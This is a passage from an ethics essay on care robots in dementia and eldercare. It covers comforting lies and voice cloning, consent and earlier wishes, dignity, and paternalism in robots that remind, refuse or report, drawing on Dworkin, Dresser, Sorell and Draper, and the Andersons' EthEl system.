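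Repetition makes harm more likely. Cox and colleagues point out that a therapeutic lie may work less well the more often a carer uses it. A robot would therefore need new lies, and one that makes up a new reason for John's absence every night will sooner or later contradict itself or Nora's daughter. Such contradictions are especially risky for people with paranoid beliefs, because Kirtley and Williamson note that they may already be looking for evidence that others are lying to them.

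The transparency condition makes more sense if the robot must be open about the lie with other people rather than with Nora. Being open with her seems to rule the lie out, because an answer she has been told is false will not comfort her. Her daughter and doctor could agree to the deception beforehand, and the robot could record every false answer for someone to read. Nora might have agreed to it herself while she still understood. These safeguards are close to what the inquiry asks of human carers, but they protect Nora only if someone reads the record.

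"He'll be back at six" therefore fails at least one condition on most nights. Asking Nora to talk about John raises fewer problems, because the robot can do so without deceiving her about him. The robot should be equally wary of the blunt truth, because the staff who told Nora about the funeral stayed with her while she cried, and a device on a table cannot do that in the same way. It would do better to ask about John, offer to play music she likes, and contact a person if she remains upset.

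This advice doesn't cover what the robot should do if nobody answers and Nora puts on her coat to look for John in the snow. The panel would let a human carer lie to keep her safe, and it is hard to see why the robot should let her go out rather than lie. A lie would be most defensible here if it kept her indoors until help came. But if this happens often, she needs someone in the house at night, and nobody should use the lie as a reason to put that off.

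*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* would allow robots more than this. It proposes "minimally-necessary deception", which permits a robot to deceive a person as far as her wellbeing requires, provided that this does not cause her greater harm. It treats this permission as specific to care by machines, because it takes deception to be unethical under the ethics of care. This is odd, because it would let a machine say something to Nora that a nurse who has known her for years may not. By contrast, *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* argues that deceiving people with robots that look and behave like humans would hardly be justified, because care professionals could provide more help instead. That is a good answer only for homes that can hire them.

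### Scale, judgement and responsibility

A nurse who lies to Nora decides only for her, but a company that programs its device to go along with such questions decides for every owner, including a man who is only mildly confused and would be furious to find out. A bad rule could do harm in thousands of homes before anyone noticed a pattern, though a good rule would spread just as widely. The device could also ask Nora about her wedding when a nurse would be too rushed to do so.

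A machine can also repeat an agreed answer more consistently than a changing team of staff, but this helps only if the staff give the same answer. If the morning carer tells Nora that John has died and the device tells her at night that he is working late, the device adds to the inconsistency. A model that generates a new answer each time may also contradict its own earlier answers. Nora's care plan would have to cover the device, and someone would have to update it when her understanding changed.

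The people Casey and colleagues interviewed accepted a small lie from someone who knew the person with dementia, but that knowledge is hard to automate. Cox and colleagues doubt that a robot could tell who needs a comforting untruth and who would be better off with help to remember the facts, especially as a person's needs change. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, a study of residents' encounters with robot animals, shows that staff relied heavily on this kind of judgement, using residents' feelings about the robot to decide how to talk about it. The study calls guidelines that simply demand transparency somewhat naive. A talking companion, unlike the robot animals, has to read the resident's feelings and answer at the same time, often with nobody else in the room.

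Responsibility is clearer when a person lies than when a device does. A carer can explain herself to her manager, to Nora's family and, if she is a nurse, to her professional body. If a device's lie sends Nora out to the bus stop, the manufacturer may blame the home's settings, the home may blame the language model, and Nora's daughter may find that she gave consent by ticking a box. Cox and colleagues ask who is liable if such methods turn out to be harmful, distressing or coercive. They add that a company which controls and records these conversations centrally may face more lawsuits or need stricter oversight. The recordings could help establish who is responsible, whereas most lies by human carers leave no record.

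### Speaking in the husband's voice

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, so a family could have the device answer Nora as John. Some care homes have long played residents recordings that relatives made for them, a practice called simulated presence therapy. A daughter who records a message chooses her words, means them, and can keep a promise to visit. If the device told Nora in John's voice that he was on his way, nobody would mean the promise or be able to keep it. Studies of what carers say to residents cannot show whether such a voice would calm Nora or upset her.

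Kirtley and Williamson note that some people with dementia enjoy talking to a loved one who has died, and ten minutes with John might be the best part of Nora's day. But the voice would go beyond playing along with her belief by giving her new evidence for it every night. The more convincing it was, the more reason she would have to ask why he never comes home. The panel objected to much less than this. It wanted homes to avoid "environmental lies", such as painted shop fronts and bus stops where no bus comes, and it preferred real animals and children to dolls and robot seals.

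A real recording of John, such as a holiday video or an old answering machine message, would avoid most of these problems. A carer could play it and talk about him with Nora, much as the staff did with the photographs.

Families may be more tempted to clone the voice of someone living. If Nora's daughter could not ring every evening, she could let the device call in her voice. The daughter would have agreed to this, but Nora would not have. Nora would tell the voice about her sore hip or her bad night and believe that her daughter knew.

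## Consent and earlier wishes when understanding fades

A resident who understands that a robot cat is a machine can agree to hold it, but then she is not deceived. If she takes it for a live cat, she may welcome it, but she has not agreed to be mistaken about it. Only someone else can accept the mistake for her, unless she did so herself while she still understood. Relatives may care as much about keeping her calm as about keeping her well informed, and a woman who decides in advance has to guess what dementia will be like.

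### What residents and relatives agreed to in Queensland

In the Queensland trial of Paro, relatives probably signed most of the consent forms, because the residents' cognitive scores were so low. The residents gave only spoken assent at each session.

Under the trial's protocol, *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation* (Moyle, Beattie and colleagues, 2015), researchers asked families to agree to a study "exploring robotic animals" and to whichever treatment their relative's care home received. A daughter could not accept the moving seal and refuse the switched-off one, even if she knew that her mother hated soft toys. Randomised trials need this rule because groups chosen by families would differ from the start. The daughter could still withdraw her mother at any time without giving a reason, or stop the sessions and let the researchers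 keep collecting data.

The relative who signed the consent form knew that Paro was a robot, but the script for introducing it to the resident did not use that word. Under the protocol, the assistant began each session, up to three times a week, by introducing Paro as "a companion animal" that could move and would respond to stroking and to the resident's voice. The assistant also introduced the switched-off seal as a companion animal, but one that could not move.

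An alert listener might guess that the seal is artificial from being told that it can move, since people don't introduce live pets that way. Most of these residents could not have worked that out. The script contains no outright lie about Paro, but it makes it easier to mistake the seal for a live animal. "This is Paro, a robot seal" would have been just as short, and spoken assent would have meant more from any resident who could understand it.

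Even with better wording, a person who assents to stroking a seal has not assented to being filmed, wearing a sensor armband, or losing the seal after 15 minutes, which made some residents angry. Refusals are also hard to count. Moyle and colleagues report that 13 people in the Paro homes and 14 in the toy homes had consent but never started because they had refused or were unavailable, compared with five in the usual-care homes. These figures do not separate people who refused from those who were unavailable, for example because they were in hospital.

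### Reading a yes without words

*Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* describes a study on a specialist hospital ward where the researchers thought written consent would be too burdensome for the patients. Instead, an assistant asked for spoken assent and watched each patient's face and body language for signs of willingness or refusal. The researchers used posters to tell families about the study and recorded no names. This approach seems reasonable for a short session with a harmless device, but it would not be enough for a talking companion that keeps recordings.

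Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, argue that strict consent rules can harm the people they are meant to protect. Drawing on their work with the robots Paro and LOVOT in Canadian care homes, they describe Mr Lee, a resident with advanced dementia who cannot sign a consent form and has no relative to sign for him. The ordinary rules would exclude him, although he is among the loneliest people in the home. A care aide who knew him noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others played with the robot, and she argued for including him. During the sessions, she and the researcher watched for signs of discomfort, such as turning away.

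This is a good argument against leaving Mr Lee out, but his smile is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. He may have been leaning towards the people and the laughter rather than the robot. The aide and the researcher both wanted him to take part, so neither was well placed to doubt their reading of him. His refusals are easier to read, since a man who turns his head away from a robot probably does not want it near him. Staff could therefore treat any sign of refusal as final for the day and a smile as permission for only the next few minutes.

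That only works if somebody is watching. When the researchers returned to a home to collect a Paro they had left there, they found that staff had put it with residents and left them unsupervised. A resident who didn't want the seal would have had to push it off her lap herself.

Staff can also go wrong earlier, when they choose whom to ask. In one home they invited only English speakers to the Paro sessions, so Mrs Zhang, who speaks Mandarin, sat by herself and watched. When a researcher later offered her the seal, she hugged and kissed it and told it about her white cat and how much she missed her family.

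### The scientist and the robotic cat

Helen, an invented example, is a retired chemist who despised pretence all her life. She refused to tell her children that Father Christmas existed, and at seventy she told her daughter, "Don't let anyone fob me off with toys." She is now 84 and has fairly advanced dementia. She adores a robotic cat that a volunteer left in the lounge of her care home. She has named it, sleeps with it beside her, and scolds the staff for not feeding it. Her daughter has to decide whether the cat should stay.

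In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for following a person's earlier wishes. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes her life a good one. A taste for warm baths is an experiential interest, and wanting to be truthful is a critical one. Dworkin thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He argues that someone with advanced dementia can no longer do this, so her earlier decisions, made when she still could, have authority over what happens to her.

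Dworkin applies this to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. He imagines that she had once signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia. He concludes that treating her would violate her autonomy even if she was enjoying her life, though he allows there might be other reasons to treat her.

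On this view, Helen's daughter should take the remark about toys seriously. Helen's contempt for pretence was a conviction, and by her own standards, spending her last years mothering a machine makes her life as a whole worse. But a strong opinion may not express a critical interest. If Helen simply found toys silly, her dislike was a taste, and tastes change. Her daughter would need to consider what Helen feared when she made the remark. She may have feared neglect, with a toy in place of visits, in which case her daughter can honour the wish behind the remark by visiting.

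The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, replying in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), doubts that most people see their lives as a story whose last chapter has to match the rest, since many take life as it comes. She also points out that people who write instructions for a future with dementia know little about what it will be like for them. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer revise her earlier decision, whereas a patient with capacity who refuses an operation can still change her mind. Dresser therefore thinks that carers should give priority to the person's current interests, including pleasure, comfort and freedom from distress.

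Dresser's reply is persuasive in Helen's case. At 70 Helen pictured a humiliating toy, but the robot she has at 84 is warm and purrs when she strokes it. Taking it away would cause her grief for the sake of a principle she no longer remembers. Dworkin's example involves a life-and-death decision, and overriding someone's present happiness is much harder to justify when the aim is to prevent a minor embarrassment.

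However, Helen's present interests include more than her present mood. A carer who considered only how calm she looked could approve almost any illusion. But Helen also has an interest in not panicking when the batteries fail, and perhaps in having a conversation she no longer knows how to ask for.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees with both of them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them. People who value something think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel proud of living up to it or ashamed of failing. They can do this without remembering their whole lives or planning the rest of them. One of her examples is a man with Alzheimer's who cared about helping a psychologist with his research and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler".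 Such people have lost much of the ability to act on their values, so carers should find out what these are and help to put them into practice.

On Jaworska's view, Helen's daughter has to look more closely at what Helen values now. If Helen only likes the feel of the fur, her daughter can weigh the cat as a pleasure. If she is proud of looking after it and ashamed when she forgets it, she values caring for a creature that needs her. That may count against the robot, because it does not need her. Looking after a plant, a visiting dog or the home's goldfish would give her what she values. Helen may also still hold her old conviction. If she snaps at a nurse who talks to the cat in a silly voice, or is furious when she catches someone humouring her, honesty is one of her present values, and Dworkin's and Jaworska's views support the same answer.

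None of these views gives a good reason to lie to Helen about the cat. Her daughter could let her keep it, and ask staff never to say it is alive and to answer truthfully if Helen asks. This respects part of what Helen wanted at 70 without taking anything away from her at 84. Earlier wishes should count for more before a robot arrives than after, because Helen would have lost nothing if the volunteer had brought a different gift.

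Care homes do see people change like this. Hospital News' *Fostering connection in long term care with the help of social robots* describes a man whose affection amazed everyone present because they had never seen that side of him. The people around him cannot easily tell whether this was a departure from his character, as Dworkin might call it, or a part of him that he had kept to himself for eighty years.

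### What people say when someone asks them

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, surveyed adults in the United States online. More than two thirds did not think that an artificial companion would make them feel less lonely, and about as many were uncomfortable with the idea of being allowed to believe that one was human. The question about deception is close to Helen's case, but the prospect of mistaking a robot for a human is probably more disturbing than that of mistaking one for a cat. Sætra cites research in which older people accepted robots less readily than younger people did, and people were more reluctant to have robots in care than in industry.

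People who have met a robot tend to view it more favourably. For *It's always happy to see me* (2025), Hung, Wong and colleagues took two LOVOT robots to a private care home in British Columbia for four weekly sessions in the autumn of 2023. Thirty-six residents, seven relatives and two members of staff took part. The researchers first held a meeting to explain the robot and answer questions. Families signed consent forms, residents gave spoken assent at each activity, and nobody tried to persuade a resident who declined. The team disabled the robots' cameras and kept them offline, so no data went to the manufacturer. Residents said what they liked and disliked about the robots and what they thought of having them in the home.

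Residents enjoyed the robots, and some found imaginative uses for them, which the researchers thought was partly because the robots didn't speak. Residents with physical or cognitive impairments felt accepted because LOVOT responded warmly whatever they did. The study's title, presumably a resident's words, doesn't show whether the speaker believed the robot was happy or was speaking figuratively, as people do when they say a car hates the cold.

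Other residents did not like LOVOT, and Hung and colleagues made "Not for me" one of their four themes. Their sample probably understates the dislike, since a staff member who knew the residents helped them recruit people willing to take part. The sessions were also social gatherings with relatives and visitors, so part of the pleasure may have come from the company.

Low (2025), in *LOVOT*, asked more directly what people took the robot to be. In a Singapore hospital project, 54% of participants felt during the interaction that LOVOT was not a real pet. This does not necessarily mean that nearly half thought it was one, because the 19 participants included eight members of staff, and only six of the 11 patients had a diagnosis of dementia. Some participants probably skipped the question, since 54% of 19 is not a whole number. Low gives no separate figure for the patients with dementia, whose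 beliefs matter most here.

Relatives can supply information that residents cannot. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* reports that Moyle's team interviewed 20 relatives of people in the Queensland trial, half from the Paro group and half from the toy group. A daughter can say whether her mother loved animals or hated being fussed over, and she may be the only person who remembers what her mother thought of dolls. She is less reliable on how her mother feels about Paro when nobody is visiting. *Using a therapeutic companion robot for dementia symptoms in long-term care* (2017) re-examines the team's films of five residents to compare their individual responses to Paro. A carer deciding about one resident needs this kind of detail more than a group average.

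### A vote by the people concerned

At the end of their 2006 paper, Sparrow and Sparrow proposed that care robots, and the spending of scarce money on developing them, are ethical only if the people they are meant to serve would endorse them in a deliberative poll. In this kind of poll, organisers bring together a representative sample of a community, give it plenty of time and access to experts, and then ask for a vote. The older people taking part would hear from robotics researchers, who could advertise their products, and from critics.

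Sparrow and Sparrow argued that asking older people whether they would prefer a robot to no carer at all would misrepresent the choice. They said the poll should also offer more expensive human care, human care for shorter periods, and campaigns to change what governments spend on older people. It should ask whether participants would rather the same research money went to solutions that rely on people. They thought it highly unlikely that participants would approve most of the proposed uses of robots, and challenged robotics researchers to prove them wrong.

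Nobody appears to have run such a poll in the twenty years since. The nearest efforts are consultations. *Designing user centered policy for social robotics* (2025) reports one with older people and the dementia community about policy for these robots. The Edwin S.H. Leong Centre for Healthy Aging's *IDEA Lab Highlights Ethical Approaches to Using Social Robots in Long-Term Care* describes workshops that Hung's team held with residents, staff and families. Workshops can bring out worries researchers had not thought of, but they do not produce an informed vote by a representative sample.

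A poll would be worth running, mainly because it would make people compare the robots with realistic alternatives. Sparrow and Sparrow also suspected that older people are more enthusiastic about a robot when researchers ask for their opinion than they would be if an institution simply introduced it. The same suspicion applies to the happy LOVOT sessions.

However, a vote could not settle what should happen to Helen's robotic cat. Most people with advanced dementia could not take part, so healthier people would be voting on a condition they can only imagine. Dresser raises the same objection to advance instructions. A majority against robotic cats would also be a poor reason to take one from a woman who loves hers. And contrary to what Sparrow and Sparrow expect, fully informed participants might decide that they would not mind being fooled by a robotic cat once they no longer knew their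 own children.

### Dignity and toys

Helen's daughter may simply worry that her mother looks ridiculous. Critics call this infantilisation, treating an adult like a child. Hung and colleagues accept that robots shaped like animals or children may make some residents feel demeaned. Sætra names infantilisation alongside deception as a threat to the dignity of people in care, and he thinks this concern remains even if the patient is happier. Sparrow and Sparrow consider it a gross lack of respect to give robots jobs in which older people need affection, and they see enthusiasm for such robots as part of a habit of treating older people as a problem to solve.

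In *Robots and human dignity* (2014), Amanda Sharkey draws on the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt, who distinguishes several kinds of dignity. One belongs equally to every human being, and neither dementia nor a toy can remove it. Others depend on a person's rank and achievements or on her moral conduct. The kind most at risk in a care home is the dignity of identity, a person's sense of herself as someone with a history, a body of her own and relationships with others. Other people can damage this by humiliating her. Helen spent forty years in a laboratory, and a nurse who coos over her and her "kitty" might humiliate her in this way.

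Sharkey also considers the capabilities approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum helped to develop. It ties dignity to what a person is able to do and be, such as whether she can play, feel attachment, be with others and have some control over her surroundings. By this standard, a robotic cat might add to Helen's dignity if it gives her something to be fond of and gives other residents a reason to talk to her. It would reduce her dignity if staff used it as a reason to stop talking to her.

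The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same afternoon. A photograph of Helen kissing a toy cat might have embarrassed her when she was a chemist, even though the afternoon gives her more to do and care about than the previous one did. Her former laboratory colleagues will probably think first of the embarrassment, while the aide who sees her every day will notice that she has more to do and care about.

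Refusing to let Helen have the cat is also disrespectful. Adults collect model trains and keep old teddy bears, and nobody takes these away to protect their dignity. Taking her cat away because it is childish would treat her as a child in a more serious way, by overruling her wishes about something that hurts nobody. Robots also differ in this respect. Hyodol, the Korean doll, acts like a seven-year-old, which gives its owner the role of a grandmother, although some grandmothers will find this insulting.

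Much of the infantilisation comes from how people behave around the robot. Staff can drop the cat on Helen's lap while talking over her head to a colleague, or they can offer it and wait for an answer. They can also speak to her in their ordinary voices, ask permission before photographing her with the cat, and put the camera away if she frowns.

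## Paternalism: robots that remind, persuade and refuse

Helen's daughter would be acting paternalistically if she took the robotic cat away to protect her mother's dignity. Care robots can also interfere with people for their own good, for example by nagging a man about his tablets or refusing to fetch him another whisky.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo) defines paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his definition, one person acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

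1. The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first person does it only because they believe it will make the other better off, or serve the other's interests or values.

A man who asks a device to remind him about his tablets has consented to the reminders, so they are not paternalistic. A care home that locks its front door purely to avoid lawsuits isn't paternalistic either, though it may wrong its residents in other ways. Dworkin wonders whether it is too strict to require that paternalists act only for the person's good, because people often act for several reasons, and care homes usually do. He counts lying as interference, so a carer who tells Nora that her dead husband will be back at six is acting paternalistically if she does it purely for Nora's sake.

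### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalists would interfere only when someone's choice may not be fully their own. Dworkin explains this with John Stuart Mill's example of a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge and doesn't understand the warnings. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes the two by whether the person chose the action in a "substantially voluntary way".

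Two men might refuse a heart tablet for different reasons. One thinks he took it an hour ago. He is like the man who does not know about the bridge, and telling him the truth may be enough. The other knows what the tablet does, but it makes him dizzy and he would rather accept the risk of not taking it. Only a hard paternalist would keep pressing him. A robot that records only "refused" cannot distinguish these two kinds of refusal.

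Soft paternalism suits dementia care because the disease takes away capacity unevenly. It justifies less than it may seem to, though, because a woman who cannot weigh the risks of an operation may still know that she doesn't want to go for a walk. Many people's capacity is also in doubt. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, a decline greater than ageing normally brings. Designers of care robots want to help this group with reminders and safety checks.

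### The robot and the people who install it

On the usual view of such machines, a robot that reminds someone to take their tablets has no beliefs about what is good for them, so Dworkin's third condition applies to the people responsible for it. They decide whether to install the robot and, separately, what it will do.

A daughter who puts a talking companion in her mother's flat against her mother's wishes, for her mother's own good, acts paternalistically even if the device only plays music. A robot can also interfere with someone who chose it freely. If a man buys a care robot and discovers that it will not bring him cigarettes, its maker has made that decision for him, but if he knew about the rule when he bought the robot, he consented to it.

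Robot makers often choose one setting for thousands of homes without knowing anything about the people in them. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism to include interference that is indifferent to a person's values as well as interference against their will, so its definition covers this practice better than Dworkin's.

### From a reminder to a locked door

The table lists what a care robot might do about a person's choices, starting with the mildest action.

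| Action | Example | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | Mentions that a tablet is due | Ignore it |
| Repeat | Mentions it again every ten minutes | Ignore it, but with less peace |
| Persuade | Warns of a stroke, or looks disappointed | Refuse under pressure |
| Report | Sends a message to a daughter | Refuse, but not in private |
| Refuse | Will not fetch a third whisky | Fetch it without the robot, if able |
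| Block | Keeps the front door locked | Nothing without someone else's help |

The order depends partly on the person. A robot's refusal to fetch something is a small nuisance to a man who can walk to the cupboard, but it amounts to blocking for someone who cannot get out of bed. A woman who fears that her children will move her into a care home may mind the robot messaging them far more than a refusal. A twentieth reminder bothers someone who can barely hear it over the television less than someone who is trying to sleep.

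### EthEl and the missed tablet

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to make a robot choose among the milder actions for moral reasons. Their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* describes the robot, which reminds a patient to take medication and notifies an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient does not take it.

The Andersons' medication-reminder system weighs three duties: ensuring that the patient benefits from the medication, preventing harm from missed doses, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Reminding too often or notifying the doctor too soon violates the duty to respect autonomy. The Andersons call these prima facie duties, meaning that people should follow each one unless a stronger duty overrides it.

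The Andersons used a machine-learning program to derive the rule for resolving conflicts. They gave it particular cases along with the decisions that people had judged ethically correct, and it produced a general principle that fitted them. An earlier system by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, called MedEthEx, dealt with a type of dilemma that had 18 possible combinations of three duties. Four training cases, with verdicts from ethicists, were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest.

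The program learned the principle that the reminder robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons then programmed this principle into Nao, a humanoid robot that can walk to the patient, bring the medication, talk and send an email. They gave the name EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", to a fuller version that would also make rounds of a care home. They expected this version to need a more complicated principle.

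The doctor tells the robot when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm takes to develop, and the greatest good the dose could do and how long it takes to lose that good. The robot uses this information to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and recalculates as time passes.

The numbers and thresholds in this hypothetical case are illustrative, because the Andersons' article gives the principle only in words. Walter, who is 80 and of sound mind, refuses a heart tablet at 10 in the morning. The robot uses a scale where 1 is a moderate violation of a duty and 2 is a severe one. His doctor has entered a maximum harm of 2 after 12 hours and a maximum benefit of 2, which disappears over 8 hours. The example assumes that the harm and the loss of benefit both grow at a steady rate. The robot reminds Walter again when the lost benefit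 reaches 1, and emails the doctor when the harm reaches 1 or the lost benefit reaches 2.

- At 2 pm, the harm is 0.67 and the lost benefit is 1, so the robot reminds Walter again.
- At 4 pm, the harm is 1 and the lost benefit is 1.5, so the robot emails the doctor.

If the tablet were a vitamin with a maximum harm of 0 and a maximum benefit of 1, the robot would never email the doctor. This is an improvement on a pillbox alarm, which makes the same noise for a vitamin as for Walter's tablet. But if a more cautious doctor had entered 4 hours instead of 12 as the time for harm to develop, the robot would send the email at noon, before Walter's second reminder. So the doctor's estimates largely determine how much say Walter has. His reasons for refusing have no effect, because nobody enters them. If he refused the tablet because it makes him dizzy, the robot would email the doctor at the same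 time.

A later version, in Anderson, Anderson and Berenz's *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017), gives each action explicit scores on a longer list of seven duties, including keeping commitments, staying charged and preventing immobility. Reminding scores 0 for respecting autonomy, warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2. In the worked example, the principle chooses reminding, although reminding, recharging and looking for a task would tie at −1 if the robot only added up each action's scores. The learned principle therefore also has to rank the duties, and the people whose verdicts trained it have in effect decided which duties matter most. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran this approach in a simulation and on a real robot.

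The method assumes that the people supplying the verdicts agree. The Andersons accept this and think machines should not make autonomous decisions where most ethicists disagree. But ethicists may well disagree about a competent man who refuses a useful drug, the kind of patient the robot is for. The principle permits a mild form of hard paternalism towards him, because the robot challenges him even though it assumes he is competent. The method also relies on ethicists and doctors to judge how much a reminder or an email intrudes on someone, although patients know more about this.

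This approach has two advantages. The robot can state its principle when someone asks it to justify what it did, which a tired carer may not be able to do. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, also claim only that a machine can abstract an ethical principle from examples "at least in a limited domain", and deciding when to remind someone to take a tablet is a very limited one.

### Why Sorell and Draper put autonomy first

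Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, suggest that a medication sensor might alert Walter himself instead of a remote carer, and leave him free to take the tablet or not. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot for frail, isolated older people who still have capacity and live at home. Care-O-bot can fetch and carry things, keep track of its user's routine and notice falls. Sorell and Draper want the design of such robots to promote six values:

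- **Autonomy:** setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them.
- **Independence:** carrying out those goals without needing other people's permission, help or money.
- **Enablement:** having the means to carry them out.
- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain and harm.
- **Privacy:** pursuing one's goals unobserved.
- **Social connectedness:** regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe contact with strangers one chooses to meet.

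Sorell and Draper argue that when autonomy conflicts with other values, it should normally prevail, because an older person is still an adult with a life to lead. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but few people would think this gives her the right to choose his friends. Many younger people are forgetful or cannot move easily, and they still make their own decisions. So unless older people are cognitively impaired, they should have the same right to make mistakes and take the consequences.

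Sorell and Draper put autonomy ahead of safety. They agree that a robot should refuse to drop its owner over a balcony, even on request, because it normally could not tell whether the request was autonomous or came from, say, a treatable depression. But they point out that many risks lead to nothing worse than bruises. Someone who would rather be bruised for a week than sit still or use a walking frame should be free to get up and to switch off the robot's prompts about the frame. A fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they would still set the threshold for interference quite high, because an overcautious robot would leave people with very little control over their lives.

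Their argument about the balcony also needs to account for the size of the harm. A robot can't tell whether a request for a biscuit is fully autonomous either, but nobody thinks it should refuse to bring one. The balcony is different because a fall could be fatal. The worse the harm and the harder it is to undo, the surer a robot should be that a request is autonomous before obeying it. This is close to the Andersons' principle, which also depends on the size of the harm. The two positions differ more over who sets the threshold and whether anyone else finds out.

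Sorell and Draper apply their framework only to people with moderate physical disability and nearly full cognitive function. The framework therefore does not establish what a robot should do for the residents in the Queensland trial, or for someone who is competent in the morning but not in the evening.

### The exercises and the whisky

Suppose Rosa, who is 78 and of sound mind, agreed to have a robot lead her through exercises after a hip operation, but after two weeks she refuses to do them. Sorell and Draper note that physiotherapists coax, persuade and sometimes coerce patients because recovery restores patients' independence. They think whether a robot may do the same could depend on what Rosa agreed to when it arrived. They also treat her refusal as more than a matter of taste, because it works against her own independence.

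Her agreement justifies some pressure. The robot can remind her that she wanted to walk to the shops by spring, and ask what has changed. If she says the exercises hurt, she may need a physiotherapist more than encouragement. But she must be able to withdraw her agreement, as she could with a human physiotherapist.

Sorell and Draper go further and argue that a robot does not necessarily work against Rosa's autonomy when it refuses to do things she could reasonably do herself. For example, it might leave her cup in the kitchen so that she has to walk there. This is acceptable if Rosa asked for it, as people ask friends to hide their cigarettes. If she didn't, it fits Dworkin's definition of paternalism fairly well, and if she depends on the robot for other things, its programmers have a lot of leverage over her.

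Walter's third whisky is a harder case, because drinking can do more than minor harm. Sorell and Draper mention robots that enable people to eat, drink or smoke excessively, and compare the problem to public health, where what people want may be bad for them, but they do not settle it. Their preference for autonomy suggests the robot should fetch the drink, perhaps after telling him once that this is his third and that it may not mix well with his tablets.

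A refusal might not make Walter safer. If he can walk, he will fetch the whisky himself, and after two drinks he could easily fall. If he can't, the refusal stops him from drinking in his own home, although he is competent and is breaking no law. A human carer might still refuse to pour on grounds of conscience, a reason that doesn't apply to a robot, though the robot's maker may reasonably not want to sell a machine that keeps serving an alcoholic.

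But if Walter has dementia and has forgotten the first two glasses, the robot should tell him about them, as the soft paternalist tells the man about the bridge. If he forgets again ten minutes later, he may drink all evening without having chosen to drink that much. Limiting the supply would be soft paternalism in that case, and the people who care for him should decide whether to do it, preferably based on what he said about drinking while he could still understand the choice.

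### Telling the family

Reporting to relatives is an unusual form of interference because it leaves a person's choice alone but changes who knows about it. Sorell and Draper think that care robots normally should not pass on information about their users, or let anyone into the house, without permission. They value privacy partly because it lets people discover their own limits unobserved. If a bath overflows, the system can shut off the water and ask the user what to do next. Asking an outsider instead would undermine the user's autonomy, unless the user was incapacitated.

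They make some exceptions, allowing that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall to a carer or a medical service even if the person objects. This fits poorly with their suggestion that a competent person should be able to decide whether a fall is an emergency. One way to reconcile the two is for the robot to ask first and call for help if it gets no sensible answer. ElliQ, which offered to contact a woman's relative when she kept feeling unwell, already works roughly like this.

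Reporting falls is also easier to justify than reporting habits. Sorell and Draper give the example of an older person who likes the company of someone younger, whom the family suspects of wanting their relative's money. The family would like to know about the visits, and they may be right about the visitor. But adults normally choose their own company, and such reports could give busybodies power over a competent person.

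A daughter who does her father's washing and drives over at night when he falls may want reports from his robot so that she can sleep. This may be a good reason, and it is not paternalistic, because the reports are for her benefit. Sorell and Draper consider whether people who depend heavily on carers should accept more monitoring. They say the question does not arise for the people they have in mind, who need only moderate help, and that in general carers must justify overruling an older person's decisions. That answer is inadequate for families whose relative has started to decline.

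Older people's views on monitoring support caution. Sorell and Draper report that users of telecare, the remote alarms and sensors that many older people have at home, dislike losing control over who finds out that they are getting frailer. Some also dislike feeling watched. But there are anecdotes of lonely people setting off their alarms just for human contact, so not everyone wants to be left alone.

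Most of this evidence comes from studies of sensors rather than robots, or from people considering robots they did not own. Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical dimensions of human-robot interactions in the care of older people*, held 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands on the values that should govern social robots. Such groups can show what people expect to mind, but someone who has lived with a device for a year may mind other things.

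Recent accounts from people who live with these robots are mostly news reports. Anthony Niemiec sometimes tells his ElliQ to leave him alone, and some younger, more independent people find the Hyodol doll noisy or annoying. These accounts suggest that frequent prompting irritates some users, but they do not show how many people switch the prompts off or start hiding things from the device. A useful study would randomly assign homes to a robot that reports automatically or one that asks before reporting, then compare how quickly help arrives and how many people stop using the robot.

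### Nudges

Robots can also influence people without refusing them anything. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. Dworkin's examples include putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria and using smaller plates so that people eat less. Sunstein also counts reminders and warnings. A robot that brings Walter's whisky in a smaller glass would be nudging him.

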